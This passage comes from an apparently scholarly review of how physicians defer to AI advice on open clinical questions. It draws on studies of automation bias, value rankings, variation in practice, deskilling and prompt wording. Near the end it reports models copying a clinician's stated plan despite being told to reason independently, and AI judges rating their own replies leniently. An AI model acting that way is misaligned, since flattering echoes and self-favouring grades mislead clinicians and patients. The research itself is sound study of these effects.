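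The researchers had made up the suggestions, and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, so the experiment shows how far radiologists can be misled but not how often that happens at work. Its finding about experience has held up in smaller studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which an AI had sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called such scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the false mark, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

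### From answer keys to open questions

An open clinical question can include smaller questions that have a right answer. Whether to give a blood thinner to the 72-year-old with atrial fibrillation after surgery is a matter of judgement, but there is a correct dose for that patient's kidney function. A model can get the dose wrong, invent a trial or overlook a drug interaction, and the results above apply fairly directly to such mistakes. It is less clear what happens when the facts are right but the recommendation is poor.

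One view is that physicians will probably defer more on questions with no single correct answer, because the advice is harder to check. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check an AI's mark on an image by looking at that spot, whereas checking a diagnostic conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Checking a recommendation to wait rather than operate takes at least as much reasoning. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 experiments in which people made errors while using automated help. Automation bias appeared even when people had only one task, typically when the task was diagnosis and the automated answer was hard to verify. However, only six of the 40 experiments came from health care, and few of the 40 tested the bias statistically against a control condition.

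Evidence from prescribing is less favourable to this view. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed errors the software had failed to flag and acted on clinically wrong alerts, but no more often when the task was more complex. The experimenters had expected complexity to increase these mistakes. However, a complex prescription differs from an open question because it may involve many drugs and still have only one safe answer.

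Physicians follow AI under uncertainty when they have little other information. In the first experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were false, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned after each decision whether that patient had recovered, yet they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At those recovery rates, the difference means about 17 fewer recoveries per 100 patients labelled less sensitive.

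Following the label was sensible at the start, because it was the only information the physicians had about each patient. They were mistaken to keep following it as evidence against it accumulated. At the end, they still rated the drug as more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive. They had treated the other patients less often, which gave them fewer chances to see that the drug worked. In a real clinic, physicians would know much more about each patient, so they might depend less on the label, but they would rarely get such quick and clear feedback.

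The opposing view is that physicians see open questions as theirs to decide and use AI mainly to inform the decision. Most of the German general-practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that responsibility stayed with the physician, and one said, "I make the decision." In the sepsis experiment described earlier, physicians chose exactly the recommended plan in only about a quarter of decisions.

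Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, surveyed 420 American primary care physicians about a fictional AI tool. Those who imagined using it to decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant said they would trust it less, and rely more on their own examination, than those who imagined using it to decide on a referral for an ADHD assessment. The differences were at most about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale and came from exploratory analyses. They are also better evidence about risk than about how open a question is, because both are management decisions and the researchers chose them to represent higher and lower risk.

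Clinicians give mixed accounts of their independence. Trainees in the German study also thought that the breadth of general practice and the lack of a colleague to ask made it easier to accept suggestions without enough checking, and three recalled cases in which they had risked being strongly influenced by a model. Clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* wanted AI only for confirmation when guidelines already settled a decision, and were open to help with their reasoning only when they considered the patient complex. Physicians may therefore feel most responsible for open questions and also be most willing to be influenced on them.

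One small experiment comes closer to a direct comparison. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read written reports of 15 breast-imaging cases: five benign, five malignant and five in a grey zone between the two. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which the researchers had made badly wrong for about half of the readings. The table shows how often residents then chose the recommended management, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

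| Type of case | Early-stage residents, right estimate | Early-stage residents, wrong estimate | Advanced residents, right estimate | Advanced residents, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 76% | 48% | 92% | 92% |
| Grey zone | 64% | 40% | 88% | 80% |
| Malignant | 92% | 48% | 88% | 96% |

Wrong estimates lowered the early-stage residents' scores by 24 points in grey-zone cases, compared with 28 points in benign cases and 44 in malignant ones. The residents' training predicted how often they followed a wrong estimate, but the type of case did not. These results don't support the idea that deference rises in ambiguous cases, although each percentage is based on only about 25 answers, too few to rule out a real difference. The grey-zone cases also weren't fully open, because two radiologists had agreed on one recommended plan for each. Wrong estimates lowered accuracy more for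 management (from 84% to 67%) than for the BI-RADS category (from 73% to 62%), but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

Larger studies have rarely examined such decisions. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 36 were about diagnosis and three were about prescribing. Only three used a language model, and only two measured over-reliance as agreement with wrong advice. The search ended in May 2025, so the review does not include the trials by Qazi and Chanda, which also used questions with an answer key.

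The case for expecting more deference is somewhat stronger because it rests mainly on what people did, though in tasks that had a hidden right answer. The case for expecting less rests largely on what physicians say about themselves, which Nagendran and colleagues found can be a poor guide to what influences them. Neither case is strong enough to predict how often physicians will defer, and Chanda and colleagues' figures don't show that physicians abandon a third of their good plans when a model recommends a worse one.

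In the dermatology study, physicians resisted wrong advice best when they could see that nothing cited supported it. That check is less useful on an open question, because a model can often cite a sound source for whichever plan it recommends. For the patient with atrial fibrillation, it could cite a trial showing that blood thinners prevent strokes, or evidence that they cause bleeding after surgery. Either citation would support the recommended plan without showing which plan suited the patient better.

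## Can a physician rely too much when no answer is wrong?

A physician can rely too much on advice even when every option is defensible. A physician who adopts a plan because a model recommended it may never find out that the patient, if asked, would have refused it. Following the model can do harm when it replaces talking to the patient, but it may do none, and could even help, when it replaces a habit picked up in training.

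### Variation that patients do not explain

Suppose two physicians in the same clinic treat early prostate cancer differently, one usually operating and the other usually monitoring, only because they trained in different places. A patient's treatment then depends on which of them has a free appointment. If both follow a model whose recommendations their colleagues would defend, nobody gets bad care and treatment no longer depends on who is free. One view is that physicians therefore cannot over-rely on a defensible recommendation, because over-reliance requires bad advice.

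The treatment patients get can depend on where they live. John Wennberg's Dartmouth Atlas project maps how medical care varies across the United States. *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery* (Wennberg, 2002) describes a comparison of Boston and New Haven, whose populations were similar and had surgery at nearly the same overall rate. People in New Haven were more than twice as likely to have heart bypass surgery and 50% more likely to have a hysterectomy. Bostonians were twice as likely to have surgery on the carotid arteries in the neck and 50% more likely to have a hip replaced. Wennberg calls variation "unwarranted" when neither illness nor patients' preferences explain it. *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice* (Wennberg, 2011) traces the research back to a 1938 study of tonsillectomy in British schoolchildren.

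Language models' recommendations can vary less than physicians'. In a 2017 survey, 137 primary care physicians rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to raise each of 12 or 13 preventive services with two patients, first in a 40-minute visit and then in an urgent visit with five minutes to spare. For *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), Avnat, Yanko and colleagues gave the same survey to seven models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, mostly small or older ones, and had each answer as 137 simulated physicians. The typical standard deviation of the ratings was 0.77 to 1.39 for the real physicians, depending on the scenario, and 0.40 to 0.55 for the simulated ones. In three of the four scenarios, four of the seven models also prioritised services worth more years of life per service than those the physicians chose.

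The lower variation is partly a product of the method, which gave one model 137 invented ages and job descriptions. The more uniform answers also made a common omission worse. In the short visits, 38% of the physicians but only 9% of the simulated physicians gave high priority to advice on diet, exercise or weight, which is among the most valuable services and which physicians already neglect. When the models revised the physicians' average ratings, the life-years gained per service rose modestly for long visits and stayed level or fell for short ones.

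### Shared decision-making

Wennberg's research supports uniform treatment for some kinds of care only. It divides care into three categories:

- Effective care has proven benefits and involves no serious trade-off, so nearly every eligible patient should get it. One example is giving beta blockers, which slow the heart, after a heart attack. Among regions with highly ranked heart hospitals, the share of ideal candidates who received them ran from under 40% to 83%.
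- Preference-sensitive care offers two or more acceptable options, and the choice should depend on the patient. In early breast cancer, for example, a surgeon can remove the lump or the whole breast.
- Supply-sensitive care, such as repeat visits and hospital stays, tends to follow the number of doctors and beds. In some regions served by leading hospitals, patients saw specialists fewer than four times in their last six months of life, and in others 23 times.

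A model that reminded every physician about beta blockers would remove harmful variation. Most of the open questions that physicians put to language models concern preference-sensitive care. Wennberg's remedy for variation in that care is informed choice by the patient. In shared decision-making, the physician explains the options, the patient explains what matters to them, and they decide together. Wennberg cites trials in which patients who had help understanding their options chose differently from patients who received usual care.

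Under this remedy, two similar cities might have similar rates of surgery, but neighbours with the same disease would still get different treatments. *Ethical issues with geographical variations in the provision of health care services* likewise says that variation in preference-sensitive care may reflect what different people want, but that large gaps between similar populations suggest another cause. *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, a history of the project, notes that where no treatment is clearly better, variation often reflects physicians' preferences instead of those of informed patients.

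An invented example shows how far uniform advice can help. Suppose 60 of 100 men with early prostate cancer would choose monitoring if they understood the options, and 40 would choose surgery. Their physicians never ask. Half of the physicians always operate and half always monitor, so 50 of the men get the treatment they would not have chosen. That number would fall to 40 if all the physicians followed a model that always recommended monitoring, and rise to 60 if the model always recommended surgery. Asking the men what they prefer could bring it close to zero.

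So uniform advice can improve on physicians' habits even if no one asks patients what they want, but only if it favours the more popular option, and it is still wrong for everyone who wanted the other one. The claim that no defensible recommendation does harm also depends on what "defensible" means. Monitoring is defensible for men with early prostate cancer in general, but much harder to defend for a man who understands both options and wants the tumour out. A physician who defers to the model has not checked whether the patient is such a man.

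### The values in a recommendation

A recommendation on an open question ranks some values above others. For example, advice that an older patient who often falls should take a blood thinner puts preventing a stroke ahead of avoiding a serious bleed. A physician who follows the advice also accepts that ranking, and may not notice because the advice reads like a medical conclusion.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, developed a test called ValuePrism to measure these rankings. Its 50 written dilemmas each have two options and involve conflicts among four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain.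 She might survive, but perhaps with severe disability. Her parents want all treatment to continue, while several clinicians think the procedures are disproportionate. The physician must either continue intensive care or remove the breathing tube and keep her comfortable.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited about half of the rest. Twenty-five American physicians then answered every case once, between January and June 2026. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered every case ten times in January 2026.

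The cases divided the physicians. In 24 of the 50, neither option won more than 70% of them. Chandak and colleagues measured the division with entropy, which for two options is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of answers that favour one option. Ten identical answers out of ten give an entropy of 0. A nine-to-one split gives 0.47, and an even split gives 1, the maximum. The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, which matches a split of 18 to 7. In the middle half of the cases, the splits ran from about 22 to 3 (0.529) to 16 to 9 (0.943).

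Eleven of the 12 models had a median entropy of zero, so each gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the cases. The models' answers also did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians; the correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' averaged −0.005. A physician who asked a model the same question repeatedly would therefore learn little about whether colleagues disagreed.

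The models' explanations were more balanced than their choices. On average, the answers covered 86% of the values at stake, with both options counted equally, before recommending one. The competing considerations are therefore usually in the answer, but a physician who reads only the last line will miss them and see the same firm recommendation each time.

However, the study compares many physicians with one model at a time. Each physician answered once, so the study cannot show whether a physician asked ten times would give more varied answers than a model. Consistency is usually welcome in a single adviser, but it becomes a worry when that adviser has hundreds of thousands of clients.

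The format also made the models look more decisive than they might be in practice. The prompt told them to pick one of two options, and the cases ruled out most ways of avoiding the choice. The newborn's case described a time-limited trial of treatment as not feasible, although a real team might well try to arrange one. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose but left the two options in the prompt, ten models still recommended one option in about 99% of answers. In ordinary use, a model could propose a third plan or ask what the family understands, and the physician could ask a follow-up question.

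### One ranking for many patients

Deference could change practice even without new evidence or a change in what patients want. Suppose that 28% of physicians would choose a certain option, like the minority in an 18 to 7 split. If half of all physicians defer to a model that recommends this option and the rest decide as before, its share rises to 0.5 × 28% + 0.5 × 100%, or 64%, and the minority view becomes the usual practice. If the model recommends the majority option instead, the minority option's share falls from 28% to 14%.

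The example assumes that half of physicians defer, which is probably high. In Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment, exact matches with the recommended plan rose as much as they would if about a fifth of physicians adopted whatever the system recommended. At that rate, the minority option's share in the example would rise from 28% to about 42%. The result also depends on everyone using the same model. If half of physicians defer but split evenly between two models that recommend opposite options, the share rises only to 39%.

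American clinicians appear to be concentrating on one service. According to the French-language commentary *OpenEvidence*, more than 703,000 of them were using it each month by mid-2026, and 90% of users returned from one month to the next. A patient's second opinion may be less independent than it looks if both physicians consult the same service.

How a physician words the request may affect how much of the decision the model makes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of programmers who use AI, found that AI made their code more alike in style while their overall approaches stayed varied. But it argues that approaches are more likely to converge when the user cares only about the result and leaves the method to the AI. The medical equivalent would be a physician who asks what to do, rather than asking about the risks of a biopsy for a patient who has said they dread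 one.

### How much models differ

Different models often give different advice, which weakens the fear of a single ranking. Chandak and colleagues estimated each model's priorities by scoring whether each option promotes a value (+1), violates it (−1) or is neutral (0). They then found the weights that best predicted the choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum over the four values of (weight × difference between the options' scores)

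They converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

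By this measure, the 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. Eight were no further from the pooled physicians than 95% of individual physicians were. It also matters which physician a patient sees, since the weight on autonomy ranged from 17% for one physician to 81% for another, although an estimate from 50 yes-or-no choices is rough.

All 12 models, however, gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did, and 17 of the 25 physicians gave it more weight than any model. If that holds up, using several models would not fully correct the bias against autonomy, which shared decision-making is meant to protect. But the percentages are fragile. When physicians rescored the options without seeing the original scores, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. The panel was also a volunteer sample, mainly from academic hospitals.

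*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* gives another reason to expect shared leanings. It compared versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and LLaMA with a panel of physicians on 44 cases about patient autonomy, such as refusal of treatment. The unmodified models agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.73), but each model's agreement with the physicians' consensus was only 0 to 0.32. After the researchers adapted the models to the panel's views, agreement with the consensus rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. Developers can evidently change such leanings, which raises the question of whose views they should build in.

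In *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) used the records of 67 Australian patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may never burst but is often fatal if it does. ChatGPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each assessed every patient five times. Each model gave the same answer all five times for 81% to 84% of the patients. All three agreed on whether to treat in 54 of the 67 cases, but there were systematic differences between them. Claude disagreed with the other two in eight of the remaining 13 cases, and in seven of those it recommended observation when they recommended treatment. ChatGPT and Gemini also favoured treatment more often than the hospital's specialists, though the specialists knew things about some patients that the models did not. In 63 of the 67 cases,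 the models had no stated preference to respect because the patient's preference was neutral or missing from the record.

Older models were less consistent. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems on four hospital decisions in March and April 2025, asking each system each question five times. The systems split three to three on whether to restart a blood thinner before a patient went home after a bleeding ulcer, and on whether to discharge a patient with slightly worse kidney function. They split four to two on a blood transfusion and five to one on whether to give a temporary blood thinner around a procedure. The answer stayed the same all five times in only 12 of the 24 combinations of system and case, and some systems gave one answer three times and the other twice.

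Differences between the tests may explain why Landon and colleagues' results seem to contradict ValuePrism's. Their prompts were only a few sentences long and left out most of the patient's circumstances, whereas ValuePrism's cases stated the patient's or family's wishes. Their questions also involved weak evidence more often, and ValuePrism's reviewers rejected cases of that kind. Newer models may also be more consistent. In Landon and colleagues' study, only OpenEvidence gave the same answer every time in all four cases. Its answers were also the most concise and authoritative in tone. Busy physicians may like that, but it can hide how open the question is.

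A model update can change the advice for every user at once. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Chandak and colleagues tested in July 2026, gave a different majority recommendation from GPT-5.2 on six of the 50 cases. It was also more consistent, giving the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 46 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2. A physician who had learned GPT-5.2's tendencies would have had no obvious sign that the advice had changed.

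Even if every patient received acceptable care, uniform treatment could slow medical progress. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend uniform decisions, mainly in hiring, against the complaint that a candidate rejected by a shared algorithm will never find work. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however firms decide. That reply does little to defend uniform treatment in medicine, where one patient's operation does not usually prevent another's. Hedden and Raghavan give more credit to the objection that uniformity wastes information, because many different approaches can reveal what a single one would miss. Wennberg proposed learning from variation by following similar patients treated at different hospitals. If every hospital followed the same model, researchers would have little to compare and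 would depend more on randomised trials.

### Testing for over-reliance without an answer key

Experiments that count errors, such as those that give physicians deliberately wrong advice, cannot detect over-reliance when the AI recommends a defensible plan. Two other tests could, and neither requires experts to agree on the right answer.

The first is to change the patient's preference and see whether the decision changes with it. Suppose physicians read about a patient with a small brain aneurysm. In half of the copies, the patient cannot bear to live with the aneurysm, and in the other half, they are far more afraid of an operation. Within each group, researchers randomly assign half of the physicians to receive a model's recommendation for surgery and the rest to receive one for waiting. The table gives invented figures for the share of physicians who choose surgery.

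| | Patient prefers surgery | Patient prefers to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends surgery | 90% | 60% |
| Model recommends waiting | 50% | 20% |

Here the patient's preference changes the share of physicians choosing surgery by 30 percentage points, and the model's advice changes it by 40. If a third group decided without AI, and 80% of them chose surgery for the patient who wanted it and 20% for the patient who did not, the preference would make a 60-point difference without advice and only a 30-point difference with it. That would be good evidence of over-reliance, even though experts could defend either treatment. If the preference still made a 60-point difference with advice, the advice would have influenced physicians without reducing the effect of the patient's preference.

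Researchers would still have to choose cases in which the patient's preference ought to matter. A patient's wish for antibiotics should not decide how a physician treats a cold, but experts who disagree about surgery can often agree that the patient's fear of it is relevant. A harder version of the study would use actors playing patients who reveal their preference only if asked, because a physician who has already accepted a recommendation may not think to ask.

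Chandak and colleagues ran a related test on three models by rewriting the sentences that expressed values. The recommendation differed from the usual one 3% of the time when they repeated the original case, less than 9% of the time when they reworded those sentences, and 23% of the time when they reversed the meaning, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment. So the models did respond to the content. The unchanged recommendations in the other 77% don't show that the models ignored patients. If a model had recommended surgery against a patient's wishes, reversing those wishes would only strengthen the case for surgery, and some of the rewritten sentences concerned values other than the patient's wishes. A test of physicians should count reversals that support the original recommendation separately from those that oppose it.

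The second test is to close the chatbot and ask the physician to argue for the option they rejected. A physician who chose to monitor the aneurysm should be able to explain why surgery might suit this patient and what would change their mind, such as growth on the next scan or worry that keeps the patient awake. Graders could score the answers without knowing which physicians had used AI.

This test is easier to pass without much thought, because models usually mention both sides and a physician could repeat the argument from memory. Questions about the particular patient would make that harder. Some experienced physicians also decide well but explain badly, so researchers should compare AI-assisted physicians with unaided ones instead of setting a pass mark. A physician who can argue for the alternative but chooses the same plan whatever the patient wants would pass this test and fail the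 first, which is a reason to use both.

### Loss of skill

Relying on AI could weaken a physician's judgement over time, even if it does no harm today. *Ontological deskilling* (2026) describes the usual explanation, which is that physicians get less practice, leave more of the thinking to AI and gradually move from doing the work to supervising it.

Direct evidence is limited, as only one of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraised in October 2026 measured how well physicians performed without AI after they had become used to it. In that study, physicians working without AI found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a randomised control group, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Sánchez treats it as a signal that needs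 confirming. AI can help considerably while physicians are using it. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also describes, it raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Spotting an adenoma takes attention and a trained eye, and a laboratory can soon confirm the finding. Deciding whether a frail patient should have a colonoscopy draws on other abilities. None of the nine studies tested whether that kind of judgement declines with AI use, so the colonoscopy result is only weak evidence about it.

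Physicians' judgement might decline less than their detection skills, because they still have to talk to patients and colleagues, and they could learn from a model that sets out the arguments on both sides. But any decline in judgement might be harder to notice. A hospital can track a physician's falling adenoma detection rate, but its statistics may not change when a physician stops asking patients what they want, because each plan is still defensible.

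In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about losing skills, and those with under ten years in practice were more concerned. Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, interviewed seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI tool for choosing antibiotics. Most did not expect to lose their clinical autonomy, but one physician could imagine that "people might stop reasoning for themselves". Both findings are about what physicians expect, and physicians may not be able to tell whether their own judgement has changed.

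Researchers could find out by giving physicians the preference test without AI, before they start using a model and again a year later, and comparing them with a randomly chosen group who start later. That would work for experienced physicians. But trainees who have had a model available since medical school may never develop the skill, and a before-and-after study would miss this because they have no earlier performance to decline from.

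## How does the physician's own input change the advice?

A model's advice depends on which facts the physician enters, how they word the question and whether they reveal their own view. If the physician leaves out a fact, the recommendation may not suit the patient. If they say which plan they favour, the model may return the same plan with better arguments. The physician may then count the reply as a second opinion.

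### Four ways of consulting a chatbot

Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, interviewed 22 American physicians who had worked through written cases with GPT-4. The physicians used four approaches, which differed in how much of the case they gave the model.

| Approach | What the physician enters | Interviewees who used it | A reason they gave |
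|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-paster | The whole case | 15 | It is quick, and more detail should bring a fuller answer |
| Selective copy-paster | Chosen sections | 6 | Too much text might overwhelm the model |
| Summariser | A summary in their own words | 4 | "I don't want it going down rabbit holes" |
| Searcher | A short query | 7 | They needed only one or two facts |

Nine of the physicians tried more than one approach. The team then sorted the chat logs from the two GPT-4 trials described earlier by approach, covering 95 diagnostic cases and 158 management cases. The two most common approaches were pasting the whole case and searching. Siden and colleagues had expected physicians who entered more of the case to score higher, but no approach did better than the others in either trial.

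This result counts against the idea that GPT-4 scored highly when it worked alone on diagnosis because the researchers had given it the entire case. But the physicians chose their own approach, and those who searched often knew roughly what they were going to write and wanted to check a detail, while someone with no idea might have pasted in the whole case. Similar scores therefore don't show that GPT-4 gave both groups equally good advice.

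Each approach also leaves different work to the physician. One interviewee wrote summaries to avoid "outsourcing all of my thinking", but another noticed that GPT-4 picked up details from a pasted case that they had "glossed over" in a summary. Writing a summary makes the physician think about the case, but it leaves out whatever the physician overlooked. A search can leave out the patient's details altogether. In the chest-pain study by Goh and colleagues, one query about NSTEMI, a type of heart attack, was "What medical interventions have been shown to improve outcomes for NSTEMI?" Even a good answer to that leaves the physician to work out which treatments suit the patient.

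In these trials, pasting the whole case reliably included the relevant facts, because experts had written them into the cases. A real chart may not mention that the patient lives alone or dreads hospitals.

### Deciding, asking or deferring

When a physician asks an under-specified question, such as the earlier one about when to stop a blood thinner before surgery, a model can decide on a number of days, ask for the missing facts, or defer to a clinician who knows the patient. Deciding saves time but may be dangerous. Asking helps only if the physician can find the answer and it matters. Deferring is cautious but of little use to a physician who is already the clinician in charge.

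Given the same facts about a patient, models differ widely in whether they diagnose, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, showed three models 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the facts about each of 50 synthetic patients. The models had to choose one of the three actions each time, without being told how much was missing. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra made different choices in 33.5% of the 200 matched cases. Qwen 3.8 27B differed from Gemini in 50.5% and from GPT in 61.5%.

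Qwen asked for more information in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the facts, and in half of cases when it had all of them. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the facts. Some of the difference between the models may come from their settings, because the researchers turned off GPT's reasoning and left the other two models on their defaults. The data also don't specify whether deciding, asking or deferring was correct in each case. If more than one choice was acceptable, a disagreement between two models doesn't show that either chose badly.

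A model may not request the fact that would help it most. In 105 cases, Yang and Wu compared giving Qwen a fact it had requested with giving it a missing fact picked at random. Qwen then gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after the requested fact and 57% after the random one, but its diagnoses were right about equally often (65% and 67%). The difference in how often Qwen gave a diagnosis could be due to chance. If it is real, answering Qwen's question made it more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable.

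Some replies give advice that depends on a fact still to be checked. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that recommended the emergency room if the patient's blood pressure was above 180/120, a clinic the same day if it was between 140 and 180, and a review within two weeks otherwise. A physician with a blood pressure cuff could act on that immediately, but a test that accepts only one level of urgency could not score this answer fairly.

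Clinicians disagree about when an answer is too confident for the facts available. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (July 2026), Afrasyab deleted the second half of the last message in 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of test conversations about health. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each replied to the shortened conversations. The same four models judged whether each reply dealt properly with the missing information, for example by asking a question or qualifying its advice. On a sample of 50 replies, the AI judges approved between 66% and 84%. Two independent clinicians, who did not know which model had written each reply, approved 52% and 70%.

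All four AI judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter of the two clinicians, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. The clinicians agreed with each other on 37 of the 50 replies. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies overconfident, whereas the other three models judged 30% of them overconfident. Excluding each model's verdicts on its own replies, the rate was 8% for Claude, 21% for Grok and 33% for Gemini, which was a smaller model than the others.

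These rates are a rough guide to what happens when a physician forgets a fact. Of the 33 different shortened messages in the sample, 14 still held enough information for an answer, and seven were requests for tasks such as rewriting a text, where uncertainty about the patient hardly matters. Most of the messages were also cut in the middle of a word, so the model could detect that something was missing, which it couldn't do from a physician's tidy summary.

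### Wording and answer options

Two physicians can describe the same facts to a model in different words. Researchers have tested how much the wording affects the model's advice by rewriting a case while trying to keep its medical content the same.

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages and summaries of cancer cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, adding hesitant phrases such as "sort of", or adding exclamations and words such as "really". GPT-4, two Llama 3 models, the medical model Palmyra-Med and a group of medical students said whether each patient should manage at home, come in to be seen, or have a test or referral. The researchers concluded that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students.

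Their measure makes that conclusion doubtful. They used mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the rewritten one well. It also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that says "no" to home care for every patient, before and after the rewriting, scores zero even though its advice never changed. The models in this study almost always said "no" to home care and "yes" to tests or referrals, so their low scores could reflect either uniform or unstable advice.

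Gourabathina and colleagues' results on format are easier to interpret. GPT-4 turned 100 other cases into conversations between a doctor and a patient, and then into summaries. Compared with the original cases, the summaries led the students to recommend home care over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often, while the models' average recommendations hardly changed. The summaries may have left out worrying details. A physician who relies on an AI-written summary could be missing facts before typing a question.

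The choices listed in a question can also change the answer. In *Beyond Binary Audits*, Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026) gave models ten cases of patients in pain after surgery, each with eight combinations of race and gender. The models had to say whether they would prescribe an opioid painkiller and, if so, whether to supply one week or four. The researchers then repeated the question for the same patients with two more options, a "medium" supply of two weeks and "none of the above". In a second version, the models also received passages from guidelines on pain after surgery. The table shows how often each model chose one week, which an expert had marked as correct in every case.

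| Model | Two options | Four options | Two options, with guidelines | Four options, with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 68% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 59% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 15% | 0% | 88% | 63% |

The extra options reduced agreement with the expert by an average of 21 percentage points without guidelines and 14 points with them. With guidelines, the extra options had no effect on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4, but they still affected the other two models. The guidelines also made GPT-5.4 sensitive to the order of the passages. It agreed to prescribe a painkiller in 99% of cases when the passages were in random order, but in only 86% when the researchers put them in reverse order.

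The fall, which Roy and colleagues treat as a loss of accuracy, may partly be a reasonable response to a better list of options. A model that favours two weeks would pick one week over four, because one is closer, and then switch when two weeks became available. The expert had also chosen between one week and four, and might have switched too. In a further test on cases with extra risk factors, the researchers changed "medium" to three weeks. GPT-5.4 then chose it less often (41% instead of 55%), as it should if the length of the supply mattered. GPT-4o-mini chose it almost as often as before (87% instead of 90%), which looks more like a preference for the middle option, whatever its length.

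A physician who asks "one week or four?" won't find out that the model would have answered "two" to an open question. An open question avoids that problem, though it doesn't always produce better advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked small open-weight models how urgently 60 patients needed care and had them answer either by multiple choice or in free text. Free text raised accuracy by 17 points for one version of Google's Gemma 3 and lowered it by 10 for a larger version. The same paper cites an earlier test on an asthma emergency, in which GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right every time in free text but at most 24% of the time when they had to pick a letter. Two Claude models showed no such gap.

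### When the physician states an opinion

Physicians often tell a colleague what they think before asking for advice, and many do the same with a chatbot. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how this changes the reply. They tested eight models, some with several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions, on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each version first received only the case. It then received the case again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

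The models' advice became more like the clinician's after they were shown the clinician's answer. When the models were given only the case, 20% of their replies shared at least three next steps with an expert clinician's list, compared with 54% after they were shown that list. The overlap also rose when Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the answers that clinicians had written in Everett and colleagues' trial.

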